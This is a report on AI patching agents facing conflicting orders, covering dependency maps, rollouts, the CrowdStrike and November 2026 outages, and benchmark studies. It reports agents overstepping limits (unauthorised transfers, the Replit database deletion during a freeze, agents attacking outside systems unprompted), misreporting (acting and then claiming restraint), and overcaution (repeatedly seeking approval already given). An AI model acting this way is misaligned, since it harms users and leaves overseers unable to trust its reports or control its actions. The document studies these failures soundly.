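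With request tracing, the first system to handle a request gives it a label, and each later system passes the label on and reports what it did. Engineers can then follow one payment from the checkout to the bank, which makes tracing the best of the four for finding indirect dependencies. But many companies keep only a sample of the traces to save storage. If the tool keeps one request in a thousand and the tax report makes 50 requests a quarter, the chance of recording any of them that quarter is about 5%.

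When researchers find a flaw in a shared component, package lists help staff find every program that contains it. But the lists do not show that the warehouse needs the gateway, because the two may have no components in common.

Engineers can also find dependencies by switching a system off and seeing what fails, much as Google takes its Chubby service offline on purpose. This can reveal dependencies the records omit, but it causes the interruption the agent is trying to avoid, so a company has to do it on a quiet day, well before an urgent patch arrives.

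### The gateway's dependencies

Suppose the agent combines the retailer's records and draws a graph, with an arrow from each system to whatever it needs. The arrows are:

| System | Needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Gateway | Dependency register and traffic records |
| Order confirmation page | Checkout | Request tracing |
| Refund desk | Gateway | Dependency register, but no traffic this month |
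| Caller A | Gateway | Traffic records only |
| Caller B | Gateway | Traffic records only |
| Warehouse packing system | Caller B | Traffic records only |

To find what a restart could affect, the agent starts at the gateway and follows the arrows backwards. The first step leads to the checkout, the refund desk and the two unlisted callers, and the second leads to the confirmation page and the packing system. If the agent had used only the register, it would have missed caller B and the packing system, because the warehouse's only path to the gateway runs through B.

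The engineer from the dissolved team recognises caller A as a monitoring script, which would at worst raise a false alarm. Nobody recognises caller B. It sends a burst of requests at ten past every hour, and the packing system contacts it a few minutes later. That timing suggests B checks which orders customers have paid for and releases them to the warehouse, but the agent needs the warehouse staff to confirm this.

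The agent can also check which node B contacts. If B goes through the load balancer, it can probably use one node while the other restarts. If B connects directly to one node, its requests will fail whenever that node is down, even though the checkout keeps working. In that case the agent could propose restarting the node at twenty past the hour, when B is idle, and checking that B's next burst succeeds.

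The tax report contacts the gateway directly, but it is not in the graph because it last ran seven weeks ago and nobody put it in the register. Its absence means only that the agent's sources contain no evidence of a connection. If the patch removes an old format that the report uses, the restart will go smoothly, but the report will fail at the end of the quarter, when few people will suspect the patch.

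Finding no record of a dependency is stronger evidence that none exists if the source would probably have recorded one. A year of traffic records without a connection from an unlisted program is good evidence that no such program contacts the gateway every quarter. Thirty days of such records are good evidence that none contacts it every hour, but poor evidence that none does so every quarter. An agent should therefore report what it searched and for what period, rather than claim that nothing else depends on the gateway. Under the three-way test, the possible situations still include callers that the search could have missed, unless someone with authority has accepted that risk.

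### Gradual rollout and rollback

Any map of dependencies may be incomplete, so engineers also limit the harm from those they have missed. In a gradual rollout, they install a change on a small part of the system, watch for errors and extend the change in stages. In a rollback, they restore the previous version.

A gradual rollout works best when the fault is frequent, appears quickly and stays on the machines that have the change. A small first stage can miss a rare fault. If a patch makes one payment in 10,000 fail and the first stage handles 1,000 payments, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 10%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 payments. Some faults also take time to appear. A program that slowly uses up its memory may run well for a day before it crashes, and no stage that fits within a three-day deadline would catch a failure in the quarterly tax report.

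Each stage also leaves the unpatched machines open to attack. The gateway has only two nodes, so after patching the first, the agent has to choose between watching it for longer and patching the second sooner.

A change to a shared part of a system may not have a small first stage. If the patch alters the format of a database that both nodes use, it affects both as soon as it runs. The change that led to the Cloudflare outage of December 2025 also had no small first stage.

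Rollback has limits too. It restores the flaw, and it requires another restart, so patching one gateway node and then undoing the patch would take the node out of service for at least 12 minutes. If the new version has already stored data in a new format, the old one may be unable to read it. Rollback also cannot reverse effects outside the system. If the faulty version charged 300 customers twice, somebody has to refund them, and if it released unpaid orders, the parcels may already have shipped. Finally, the machine has to be working well enough to accept the old version.

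### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed Windows computers around the world. The update was a small file of rules for detecting attacks, not a patch, but a patch could fail in the same way.

CrowdStrike explained the mechanism in a root cause analysis the following month. Its Falcon software runs partly inside the Windows kernel, where an error can stop the whole machine. Falcon's definition of one type of rule had 21 inputs, but the code that ran the rules supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every rule of that type accepted any value for the last input, so Falcon never had to read it. A rule in the July update required a particular value for that input. When Falcon tried to read the missing input, it read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checking tool had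 passed the update because it assumed that all 21 inputs would be supplied.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but many of the others crashed every time they started, before they could download the correction. Staff had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. By 29 July, ten days after the crash, CrowdStrike counted about 99% of its Windows installations as back online.

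Customers could delay new versions of CrowdStrike's Falcon program but not its rule files, which the company distributed quickly to respond to new attacks. Releasing the faulty file to a few thousand machines first would almost certainly have exposed the fault, because it occurred so often and appeared at once. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files. An agent that relies on an organisation's gradual rollout should therefore check that the rollout covers the kind of change the agent is about to make.

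### How risk grows with the number of patches

A small risk from each patch becomes a large one over many patches. If each patch independently has a 1% chance of breaking something, the chance that at least one of n patches does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 33% for 40 patches and 87% for 200.

The 1% figure is only an illustration. At 0.1% per patch, just above the rollback rate that Qualys reported, the chance of at least one failure in 200 patches would be 18%. The risk may be higher for servers that many other systems depend on.

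Failures are often linked, and the effect depends on the link:

| Assumption | At least one failure in 40 patches | At least one failure in 200 patches |
|---|---|---|
| 1% risk per patch, independent | 33% | 87% |
| 1% risk per patch, but patches succeed or fail in groups of ten | 4% | 18% |
| 2% risk per patch, because hurried staff test less | 55% | 98% |
| Patches are safe alone, but each pair has a 0.01% chance of clashing | 8% | 86% |

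The groups of ten could be patches that use the same faulty installer. A day with any failures becomes less likely, but when one patch fails, all ten in its group fail. The average stays at two failed patches in every 200, even though a manager who looked only at the chance of a failure would think the shared installer had made the company safer. Ten simultaneous failures can be much worse than ten separate ones, because the backup for one system may be among the others that failed.

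Patches can clash in pairs, so the risk grows faster than the number of patches. Forty patches form 780 pairs, and 200 patches form 19,900, about 25 times as many. Testing each patch separately would not find these clashes.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed a record 1,400 or so security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. The 1,400 figure should not go into the formula, because Microsoft bundles many fixes into each update and no customer uses all its products. But a roughly eightfold increase still gives staff far more to test, which is especially hard when deadlines are short.

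### The US outages of November 2026

In the week starting Thursday 12 November 2026, several large American services failed. A Microsoft 365 outage disrupted email for millions of people, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights from taking off nationwide. Part of the National Security Agency's (NSA) internal network went down. Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay failed, and JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble accessing their money. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) also reports outages at Bank of America and Wells Fargo.

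Many people suspected an attack. At a congressional hearing on 18 November, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, the homeland security secretary and the FBI's deputy director all said there was no evidence of one. They also had not seen attackers exploit the time that patching takes (Starks, 2026, *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*). CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said his agency had found no malicious activity behind the halt to flights (Starks, 2026, *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*).

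A second explanation soon spread, which was that organisations had broken their own systems by rushing to patch flaws that AI had found. The evidence for this is much stronger for some of the outages than for others.

Three people familiar with private talks told The Washington Sun that Wall Street executives and the NSA had blamed the outages on rushed fixes for AI-found flaws when speaking with members of Congress. Stanciuc repeats the report but did not verify it. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, separately told Forlini that badly implemented patches were linked to the outages at the banks and the NSA. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that Brian Moynihan attributes the banks' problems to real-time AI cybersecurity patching and assures customers that their money is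 safe. Moynihan is well placed to know because he runs one of the affected banks, but he also has a reason to prefer an explanation in which the bank was being careful.

In a statement on 17 November, the NSA attributed the outage to "scheduled routine maintenance". CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that Clayton and several other sources traced it to patching flaws in PHP, the programming language also covered by CISA's two-day order in October. Both accounts could be true, since an agency can install patches during scheduled maintenance. But "routine" fits poorly with the claim that the NSA was rushing, and a link to PHP does not show that AI found those flaws.

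The FAA's halt to flights has the most detailed explanation, and it doesn't involve a security patch. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that communications became unstable at 17 of the agency's 22 centres for high-altitude traffic at about 15:30 Eastern time on Friday 13 November. Flights did not resume until 20:15. The network had flooded with data, at a rate the FAA gave as 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026) reports that investigators traced the flood to two possible sources, a radar site in Texas and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. The network recovered after L3Harris blocked traffic from both.

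On 30 November L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper to fibre cable had made worse. In a statement that Burke (2026) quotes in *L3Harris Technologies*, the company said it had missed the incompatibility despite "years of exhaustive technical analysis, testing and qualification". The equipment maker HPE replied that its device at the site had worked exactly as configured, and that it does not make the router for which L3Harris has requested new software. The companies therefore still disagree about responsibility. Congressional hearings in early December added details about the upgrade. Werner (2026), in *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country*, concludes that AI does not appear to be to blame.

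The FAA's failure is still useful evidence that starting at a minor site may not contain a fault if other sites share its network. L3Harris was working at only one site, but the fault spread to the others. Isolating the sites stopped the flood, but aircraft and crews were still out of position. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million affected passengers over three days. Counts of cancelled flights alone range from nearly 10,000 to more than 12,000.

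Warner's spokesperson named the NSA and the banks but not Microsoft or Apple. None of the organisations called its outage an attack, and most blamed failed upgrades, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Stanciuc cites. An upgrade can include security patches, but it can also be a change of equipment, as it was at the FAA.

Warner's account was broader and more tentative than his spokesperson's. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) notes that he called his assessment preliminary, named no individual systems and did not establish a common cause. He said "legitimate efforts to secure our systems" had probably caused the outages, but the later findings do not support that explanation for the FAA.

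Officials also disagreed about whether the outages were connected. Clayton told the hearing that they were "unrelated". Representative James Walkinshaw answered that they were no coincidence, because everyone was "frantically patching". They could both be right about the banks and the NSA. If many organisations patch faster and test less, each becomes more likely to have an outage, even though no outage causes another. The third row of the table above shows this case, with independent failures and double the risk from each patch.

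### Who found the flaws and who installed the patches

The public accounts do not establish that AI agents installed faulty patches, though headlines that blamed AI for the outages could give that impression. Most accounts describe AI models finding flaws and organisations then hurrying to fix them. According to a CNBC report that Forlini cites, Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to work with 3,000 of its own staff on patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. This suggests that people did much of the work. Moynihan's remark about real-time AI patching could mean that AI installed some of the patches, or only that it found the flaws.

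The outages are therefore better evidence about the conditions in which an AI agent would work than about whether it would install patches more or less safely than a person. The agent would receive more patches than before, with less time for each and the same incomplete records of dependencies. It could search those records faster than an engineer, but it could also restart a hundred servers before anyone noticed that the first restart had broken something.

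### Bad implementation or necessary repair

People in the industry interpret the outages in two ways. Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that they were "a failure of implementation". He said an AI system can find a flaw in seconds without knowing what else fixing it will break, and the person who approves the patch sees the recommendation but not the systems it affects. Jeff Collins, the head of the IT company WanAware, similarly said that AI finds flaws much faster than people can test and deploy the fixes. On the first interpretation, which both men share, better dependency maps and slower rollouts could have prevented much of the disruption. Both run technology companies that could benefit if customers agree, but the agent at the gateway faces the same weakness they describe.

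Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance rejects the word "failure". He accepts that staff don't always have time to test every update fully, but he sees the disruption as a phase companies have to go through, and hopes the number of newly found flaws will peak, then fall. He compares the disruption to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is a nuisance but much better than a collapse. Representative Jim Himes took a similar view at the time of the hearing, telling reporters that faster patching might cause more frequent outages but was "vital" to security, as Starks reports.

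Steinhauer's comparison is a good argument against stopping the patches but a weaker defence of the outages, because engineers who close a bridge normally choose the hour, put up signs and arrange a detour. The bank customers had no such warning. To decide between the two readings of a particular outage, an investigator would need to know which change caused it, whether staff had checked what depended on the system, whether they could have installed the patch in stages, and how likely an attack was in the meantime. The banks and the NSA have not published that information.

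Some disruption is probably unavoidable even with good implementation. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing systems that were not designed for today's threats, while AI keeps finding serious flaws in them. The oldest systems are also likely to have the most hidden dependencies, because the people who built them are the most likely to have left. The retailer's gateway already has this problem, as the engineer could identify caller A but not caller B.

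## How well AI agents notice conflicts before they act

An agent that doesn't notice the conflict at the gateway has no reason to look for an owner or ask about the unlisted callers. It reads the order to patch, finds that its account can restart the nodes, and starts patching. Researchers have studied this kind of mistake by giving agents tasks they should not finish, mostly office work in simulated systems. They have also tested agents on real servers, but seldom with conflicting orders.

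### Pairs of tasks

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair use the same simulated system and differ in one detail. The agent should complete one task, but in the other the changed detail makes the work wrong or unjustified, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. For example, one task asks the agent to confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 draft and then write a briefing from it. In the version where the agent should hold back, the file's data gives the year as 2024 but the official register gives 2025.

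An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right. An agent that always refused would get a perfect score on the versions that call for restraint, and one that never refused would get a perfect score on the others, but both would fail every pair. An agent that ignored the details and acted at random with probability p would pass, on average, p(1 − p) of the pairs, which is at most 25%.

A pair of test scenarios for the payment gateway might give the agent the same two nodes and the same two orders, to patch now and to stay online, and leave no doubt about anything except the switch between the nodes. In one scenario, staff tested that switch yesterday under full load, and in the other they last tested it 14 months ago. An agent that restarts the first node in both scenarios is ignoring the date of the test.

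If a task involves changing something, Liu and colleagues check both what the agent did and what it told the user. A program searches the record of tool calls for the change, and a language model judges whether the agent's last message refuses or asks for clarification. An agent therefore fails if it stops halfway without telling the user, or if it makes the change and then objects to it.

| Model | Did the work when it should | Held back when it should | Passed both | Passed both: conflicting constraints | Passed both: conflicting evidence |
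|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% | 63.5% | 36.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% | 68.6% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% | 25.5% | 26.7% |
| Mean of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% | 33% | 28% |

The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, are effectively tied. Gemini more often goes ahead when it should stop, and Claude more often fails to do work it should do.

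The pairs cover eight kinds of reason for holding back. Agents did best when they lacked a tool they needed, passing 67% of those pairs on average. They did much worse with conflicting constraints, where the user's instructions contradict each other, and worst with conflicting evidence, where two records disagree. The gateway has both problems, since the patching order may contradict the uptime rule, and the inventory and the on-call rota differ on who is responsible. In the pairs with conflicting constraints, the agents could do the underlying work, passing 90% of the versions they should carry out, but they passed only 41% of those where they should hold back.

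The agents held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that involved changing something and in 61.8% of those that only asked for a report. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent will be more careful when its next command restarts a server.

In some tasks, the reason to hold back appeared only after the agent had started work. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent carried on after a tool had shown it the warning. For instance, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each made an unauthorised $500 transfer after acknowledging that the tool for verifying it was missing. More read-only checks could have helped only with the other 26% of failures.

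An agent can also act and then claim that it held back, which Liu and colleagues call post-hoc abstention. This happened in 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back. On tasks that involved changing something, the rate was about 10% for GPT-5.1 and 9% for GPT-5.2. At the gateway, such an agent would restart a node and then report that it had left the system alone because of the uptime rule. Anyone who read only the report would look elsewhere for the cause of the failed payments.

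In another 18% of the runs, the agent made no change and did not clearly refuse or ask a question. That does no direct harm in an office task, but if a patching agent stops this way, the flaw stays open and the security team may believe the work is done.

The newest models in the test were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their developers have since released newer ones. These may well do better, but progress so far has been uneven. The Claude and Gemini families improved at holding back from one generation to the next, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively. OpenAI's models got worse at handling conflicting constraints before recovering: GPT-5 passed 43.5% of the pairs, GPT-5.1 25.1%, GPT-5.2 22.2%, GPT-5.4 18.8% and GPT-5.5 40.6%. Each category has fewer than 40 pairs and each model tried each task once, so small differences mean little, but a fall from 43.5% to 18.8%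 is probably not due to chance. A company that upgrades its agent's model should therefore test the agent again.

### Seeing a conflict and saying nothing

An agent that goes ahead despite a conflict may have missed it, or noticed it and not mentioned it. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the two separately. The study took 100 detailed writing instructions and added requirements that contradicted the existing ones, such as a minimum of ten sentences for an email that had to contain exactly five.

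When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly whether an instruction contained a conflict, it scored 87.3% on a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. When they asked it only to do the writing, it told the user about the conflict in just 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and choosing a solution itself and saying so in 9%. GPT-4o did much worse. When the instruction contained one or two conflicts, it wrote the text without comment 97.5% of the time. An agent's silence is therefore weak evidence that its instructions are consistent, and asking it directly may reveal a conflict it would otherwise not mention.

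Models were also worse at spotting conflicts between different kinds of requirement. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 92.7% when both requirements were the same kind, such as two limits on length, and 74.6% when they were different kinds, such as a required phrase and a required style. An order to patch and a ban on downtime are even less alike, since they conflict only because the patch needs a restart.

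Agents that can do damage also often notice a conflict and act anyway. *ClashBench* (2026) gives agents tasks that need a resource something else is already using. It reports that, under the default instructions, agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs but often interfered with the existing user of the resource anyway. Many told the person in charge about the conflict while resolving it themselves without asking for permission. Some described their actions as routine or reversible. An agent could describe a six-minute restart that way, even though nobody can reverse the payments that fail during it.

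Results also depend on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs its commands. *ClashBench* compares the same models on the same cases in two harnesses, Claude Code and OpenCode. Whether the agent recognised the conflict differed in 18.4% of the comparisons, and whether it acted on its own authority differed in 17.9%. A company therefore can't rely on a score that the same model got in a different harness.

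Agents often fail to ask for clarification even when they easily can. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) adapted 300 programming and database tasks so that each lacked several pieces of information that the agent could not guess. In 22% of these gaps, the task contained two contradictory statements. The agents could ask a simulated colleague, who supplied the missing information whenever they asked about a gap.

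Four models from early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when they were given all the information. When they had to work out what to ask, they solved 5% to 39%, and the best model solved only about a tenth of the programming tasks. These scores understate the agents' performance, because one unanswered question was enough to fail a task. The share of gaps that an agent asked about is a fairer measure. On the database tasks, it was 61% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

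Contradictions were easier to find than missing information if the agent had read both statements. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the description of each task and no tools to explore the database. The share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%, with the smallest drop for contradictions, because both statements were often in the description. An agent at the gateway may do reasonably well if the patching order and the uptime rule are in the same message. If the uptime rule is in a calendar the agent hasn't opened, it has nothing to compare with the order.

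The researchers also found that Claude sometimes recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. They then trained a smaller model by rewarding useful questions and penalising irrelevant ones. It got better at asking questions and at finishing the tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks. Developers could therefore probably train agents to ask more often.

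### Which instruction an agent follows

An agent that doesn't report a conflict still has to act, and its choice can depend on details unrelated to either instruction. *Position, Role or Label?* tests 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on more than a thousand simple conflicts. In one, the instructions ask for the same field name in different capitalization styles. The tests change only each instruction's position and label, not its wording.

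When both instructions were in one message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either one, depending on the model. When each instruction had its own message, that share was only 23% to 63%. If a program pastes the day's rules for the gateway into one message, whether an agent using models like these restarts a node might depend on whether the uptime rule is above or below the patching order.

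Operators usually put standing rules in the system message, which comes before the conversation and is supposed to carry more weight. On tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed a rule placed there over a conflicting instruction less often than when the same text was sent first as a labelled user message. This was true of every model tested, whether or not it reasoned before answering.

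When the models followed one of two conflicting instructions, they flagged the conflict or hedged in at most 2.92% of replies. The researchers' keyword search may have missed some unusual wording, and the figure excludes replies that followed neither instruction. The largest model tested is also smaller than the leading commercial models, which may behave differently. Even so, the figure is far below the 45% that He and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

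An organisation could try to avoid the problem by giving every instruction a priority number. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* tests how well models follow such numbers, with up to 12 levels in one task. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the 853 tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%. A model passes a task only if it obeys every instruction that should take priority. A typical programming task has six of these, so a model that obeyed each one 87% of the time would pass only about 43% of such tasks.

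Other results from the same test are more worrying for an operator who wants to rely on priorities. Accuracy fell by 7 to 24 percentage points between the easiest and hardest versions, as the researchers added levels and conflicts. Slightly changing the priority numbers without changing their order flipped between 4% and 17% of the results from pass to fail or the reverse. More reasoning sometimes helped a great deal. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 15.5% with no reasoning and 60.9% with a lot of it. But in the test, somebody had already chosen the right priorities, which nobody has done at the gateway.

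### Telling an agent to be careful

The obvious remedy is to instruct the agent to stop and ask when something is missing. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) tested this instruction on seven models in 144 simulated scenarios, some involving staff records and others databases and servers. The agent lacked necessary information, confirmation or authority in 120 scenarios and had everything it needed, including the user's explicit approval, in the other 24.

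Without any such instruction, the models differed widely. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, carried out 92% of the approved tasks but stopped in only 51% of the hazardous ones. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out only 29% of the approved tasks and stopped in 62% of the hazardous ones.

A written safety policy made every model stop more often when it should, but some models then carried out almost none of the approved tasks. GPT-4o stopped in 83% of the hazardous scenarios, up from 53%, but carried out only one of the 24 approved tasks, down from 19. It kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. GPT-5.4-mini and the two Gemini models improved on both measures. With only 24 approved tasks, each one changes the score by about four percentage points, but GPT-4o's drop is too large to be chance. In the gateway's case, an agent that behaved like GPT-4o would keep asking the chief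 operating officer to approve an exception she had already granted, while the flaw stayed unpatched. A separate program that checked each tool call before it ran did better than the written policy. It stopped 88% to 91% of the hazardous actions, and the agents still carried out at least 75% of the approved tasks.

A narrower instruction worked very well in another experiment. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tests two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, on 40 projects whose instruction file no longer matched the code. The agents nearly always followed the outdated file. Codex CLI rewrote working code to fit the file in a quarter of its runs, and the project's original tests then usually failed. After the researchers added one sentence to the instructions, 91% of the agents' choices matched the code, and both agents reported the conflicts they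 found in all 160 runs.

The retailer's inventory is out of date in much the same way, so one well-chosen sentence might help there too. But in the coding projects, the agents could read the code, which was the right guide. The inventory lists the wrong owner for the gateway, and no other record is certain to be right. The agents may also have missed some conflicts, since the 160 runs show only that they reported the ones they found.

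### Tests on servers and patches

Few experiments involve real operations work. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 12 jobs, such as recovering a crashed machine or repairing a cluster's storage. The agents had full administrator rights, and nobody intervened while they worked. They passed 91.5% of the checks that the repair worked, 80.9% of the checks that it lasted (through a restart, for example), and 38.9% of the checks that they had cleaned up after themselves.

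A language model then reviewed the 16,511 commands in the records and flagged 27 as dangerous, less than 0.2%. This suggests that reckless commands were rare, but it is much weaker evidence about conflicts, because each job had an objective to meet on a test system with no customers. The review covered dangers such as destroyed data and disabled safety features, so it probably would not have flagged an ordinary restart, which could break the retailer's rule on a sales weekend.

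*SRE-Marathon* (2026) tests agents in conditions closer to those of a patching agent. It keeps an agent in charge of a running application over a long period, and its software limits which systems the agent can change and records any forbidden operation. These records could show how often agents try to overstep a limit, but not whether they can discover one that is written only in a calendar or a contract.

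Agents have become much better at writing patches. According to the survey *SoK* (2026), by November 2026 they had found, confirmed and patched vulnerabilities in real software without human help. This record is more impressive than that of the two mid-2026 models Mierczuk and colleagues tested, but it concerns correcting code, not deciding when to install the correction. Tests of patch-writing agents also don't usually examine what the agent is allowed to do. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) warns that many collections of flaws that researchers reuse to test agents have no model of permissions, so an agent could do very well on them and still restart the gateway without asking anyone.

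### The Replit deletion and other incidents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software company leaders, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. On 18 July he wrote in a post quoted by LatestLY that the agent had deleted his entire database "during a code freeze and shutdown". Two days later Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database and called this unacceptable.

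The deletion is therefore well established, but the evidence for the freeze comes mostly from Lemkin's account. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, adds "reportedly" to its description. Still, Masad did not treat the freeze as a misunderstanding. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that Replit had heard the "'code freeze' pain loud and clear", and reports that the company was developing a mode in which the agent can only plan.

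The agent's own explanation is much weaker evidence. SFist (2025) describes screenshots in which the agent called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and said it had ignored an instruction to show all changes before making them. Tom's Hardware quotes another reply in which it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". A language model can produce a convincing explanation whether or not it is true, and this agent was wrong about something easier to check when it told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, which he later did. Its replies do not establish whether it considered the freeze before it deleted anything.

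If Lemkin's account is right, the agent's orders did not even conflict, since the freeze forbade changes and the other instruction required the agent to show any change before making it. A patching agent has a harder problem, because one of its orders requires a change that the other may forbid. Replit's main remedy was to separate the development and production databases, so that an agent working in development could no longer reach the production database. That protects customers even if the agent misses the freeze again, but it would not help with the gateway, where the agent's job is to change the production system.

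Similar accidents have happened with other companies' products. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) lists irreversible actions on production systems by agents from several suppliers, including Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Cursor. The list shows that such accidents happen but not how often, because people rarely report when an agent works correctly. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes two coding agents that deleted tables from production databases. A review found that nothing had been lost, because these were temporary tables that the developers had just created and meant to rebuild. But the developers had turned off approval requests and the agents had access to the production databases, so nothing would have stopped a similar command from deleting an important table.

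*SoK* reports a more serious case from July 2026, in which highly skilled agents that OpenAI was evaluating began to attack other organisations' systems without being told to. Over a period of days to weeks, the agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws in those systems. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the evaluation group METR independently confirmed this. The case did not involve a conflict between a patch and an uptime rule, but it is a strong argument against treating technical ability as a sign that an agent will stay within its authority.

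### How far the results apply to patching

The office tasks are a fair guide to the basic skill of noticing conflicts. An agent that writes a briefing even though the file and the register disagree makes the same kind of mistake as one that accepts the retailer's inventory even though the named team no longer exists. Agents show similar failures in the tests that involve computer resources and servers, so the problem is unlikely to be specific to emails and flight bookings.

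The gateway case is harder than the tests in several ways. The conflicts in the tests are mostly clear-cut, and each task in *AgentAbstain* has only one reason for holding back. At the gateway, the agent has to find the uptime rule, realise that the patch needs a restart, notice that the switch was last tested long ago and work out what the rule's author meant. It could miss the conflict at any of these steps.

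Other differences favour a patching agent. A company can connect it to the change calendar, put a warning beside the restart command, train it on past mistakes and use a newer model than any in these tests. The researchers mostly used general-purpose agents with little preparation, so their scores are better evidence of what a company can expect from installing such an agent unchanged than of what a careful company could achieve.

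Another difference is that half the tasks in *AgentAbstain* call for restraint, whereas most patches are routine. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 patches a year, 20 of which involve a conflict, and makes mistakes at the rates in the first table. Suppose also that every time it fails to do work it should do, it has stopped unnecessarily. An agent like Claude Opus 4.7 would stop for about 16 of the 20 conflicts and about 230 routine patches. One like Gemini 3.1 Pro would stop for about 13 conflicts and 93 routine patches. Only one in 15 of the first agent's stops would be for a real conflict, so staff might begin approving its requests without reading them. The second agent would miss about seven conflicts a year.

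The real rates for patching could be much better or worse, since none of these experiments combines an urgent security order with a separate rule against downtime. A company could measure its own agent's rates by building pairs on a test copy of a system like the gateway. For the test to be fair, the uptime rule would have to be where it normally is, in a calendar that the order does not mention, and the agent would need the same model, harness and permissions as in production.

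## Why an agent should not settle the conflict by guessing

An agent that guesses can easily be right. If the switch between the gateway's nodes works, an agent that restarts them one at a time without checking will satisfy both orders, and the retailer may never learn that it took a risk. The argument against guessing has to allow for this. It has four premises:

1. The right action depends on a fact or a priority that the agent does not have.
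2. A wrong choice in either direction can do great harm, some of it irreversible.
3. Somebody else can supply the fact, or is entitled to set the priority.
4. Asking that person costs less than the mistakes it prevents.

If all four are true, the agent should ask before it changes anything. They are not true of every patch. A routine update to a test server, for example, can do little harm, so stopping to ask about it would waste somebody's time.

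### Missing facts and missing priorities

Guessing means acting on an unverified assumption about a fact, a priority or a permission that determines which action is right. An agent can avoid guessing about a fact, such as whether the gateway's switch works, by getting better data, for example from a rehearsal.

Even a capable agent can fail when it is missing facts. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models 43 planning tasks in areas such as routing, scheduling and staffing. For example, a dispatcher might ask for the day's delivery routes but forget to mention that one driver has to be back by 10:00. Depending on the model, 5% to 28% of first plans were impossible to carry out when the models had every fact from the start, compared with 58% to 98% when they had to ask for some of the facts.

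The agent cannot settle a priority by gathering more data about the gateway. Suppose it learns that the switch fails and that nobody can block the route of attack. It then has to choose between failed payments now and an open flaw until Tuesday. Which is worse depends on how much weight the retailer gives to lost sales, stolen card details and its customers' trust. The person accountable for the risk should make that choice. The chief operating officer may not judge better than the agent, but she has to explain the result to customers and the board, and the company can overrule or replace her if she chooses badly.

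An agent needs the chief operating officer's approval for an outage even if it can predict that she would give it. Her priorities are arguably facts about what she wants, and an agent that had read all her past decisions could perhaps predict her answer nineteen times out of twenty. That would be a good reason to put the likely answer in the request, so that she can confirm it quickly. But the prediction is least reliable in unusual cases, such as a serious flaw on the busiest weekend of the year.

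Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian similarly argue that company policy should determine which changes need approval, and that the model should not infer this from the wording of a request. A model can misjudge what is sensitive, and someone can persuade it that a risky action is routine.

### Harm in both directions

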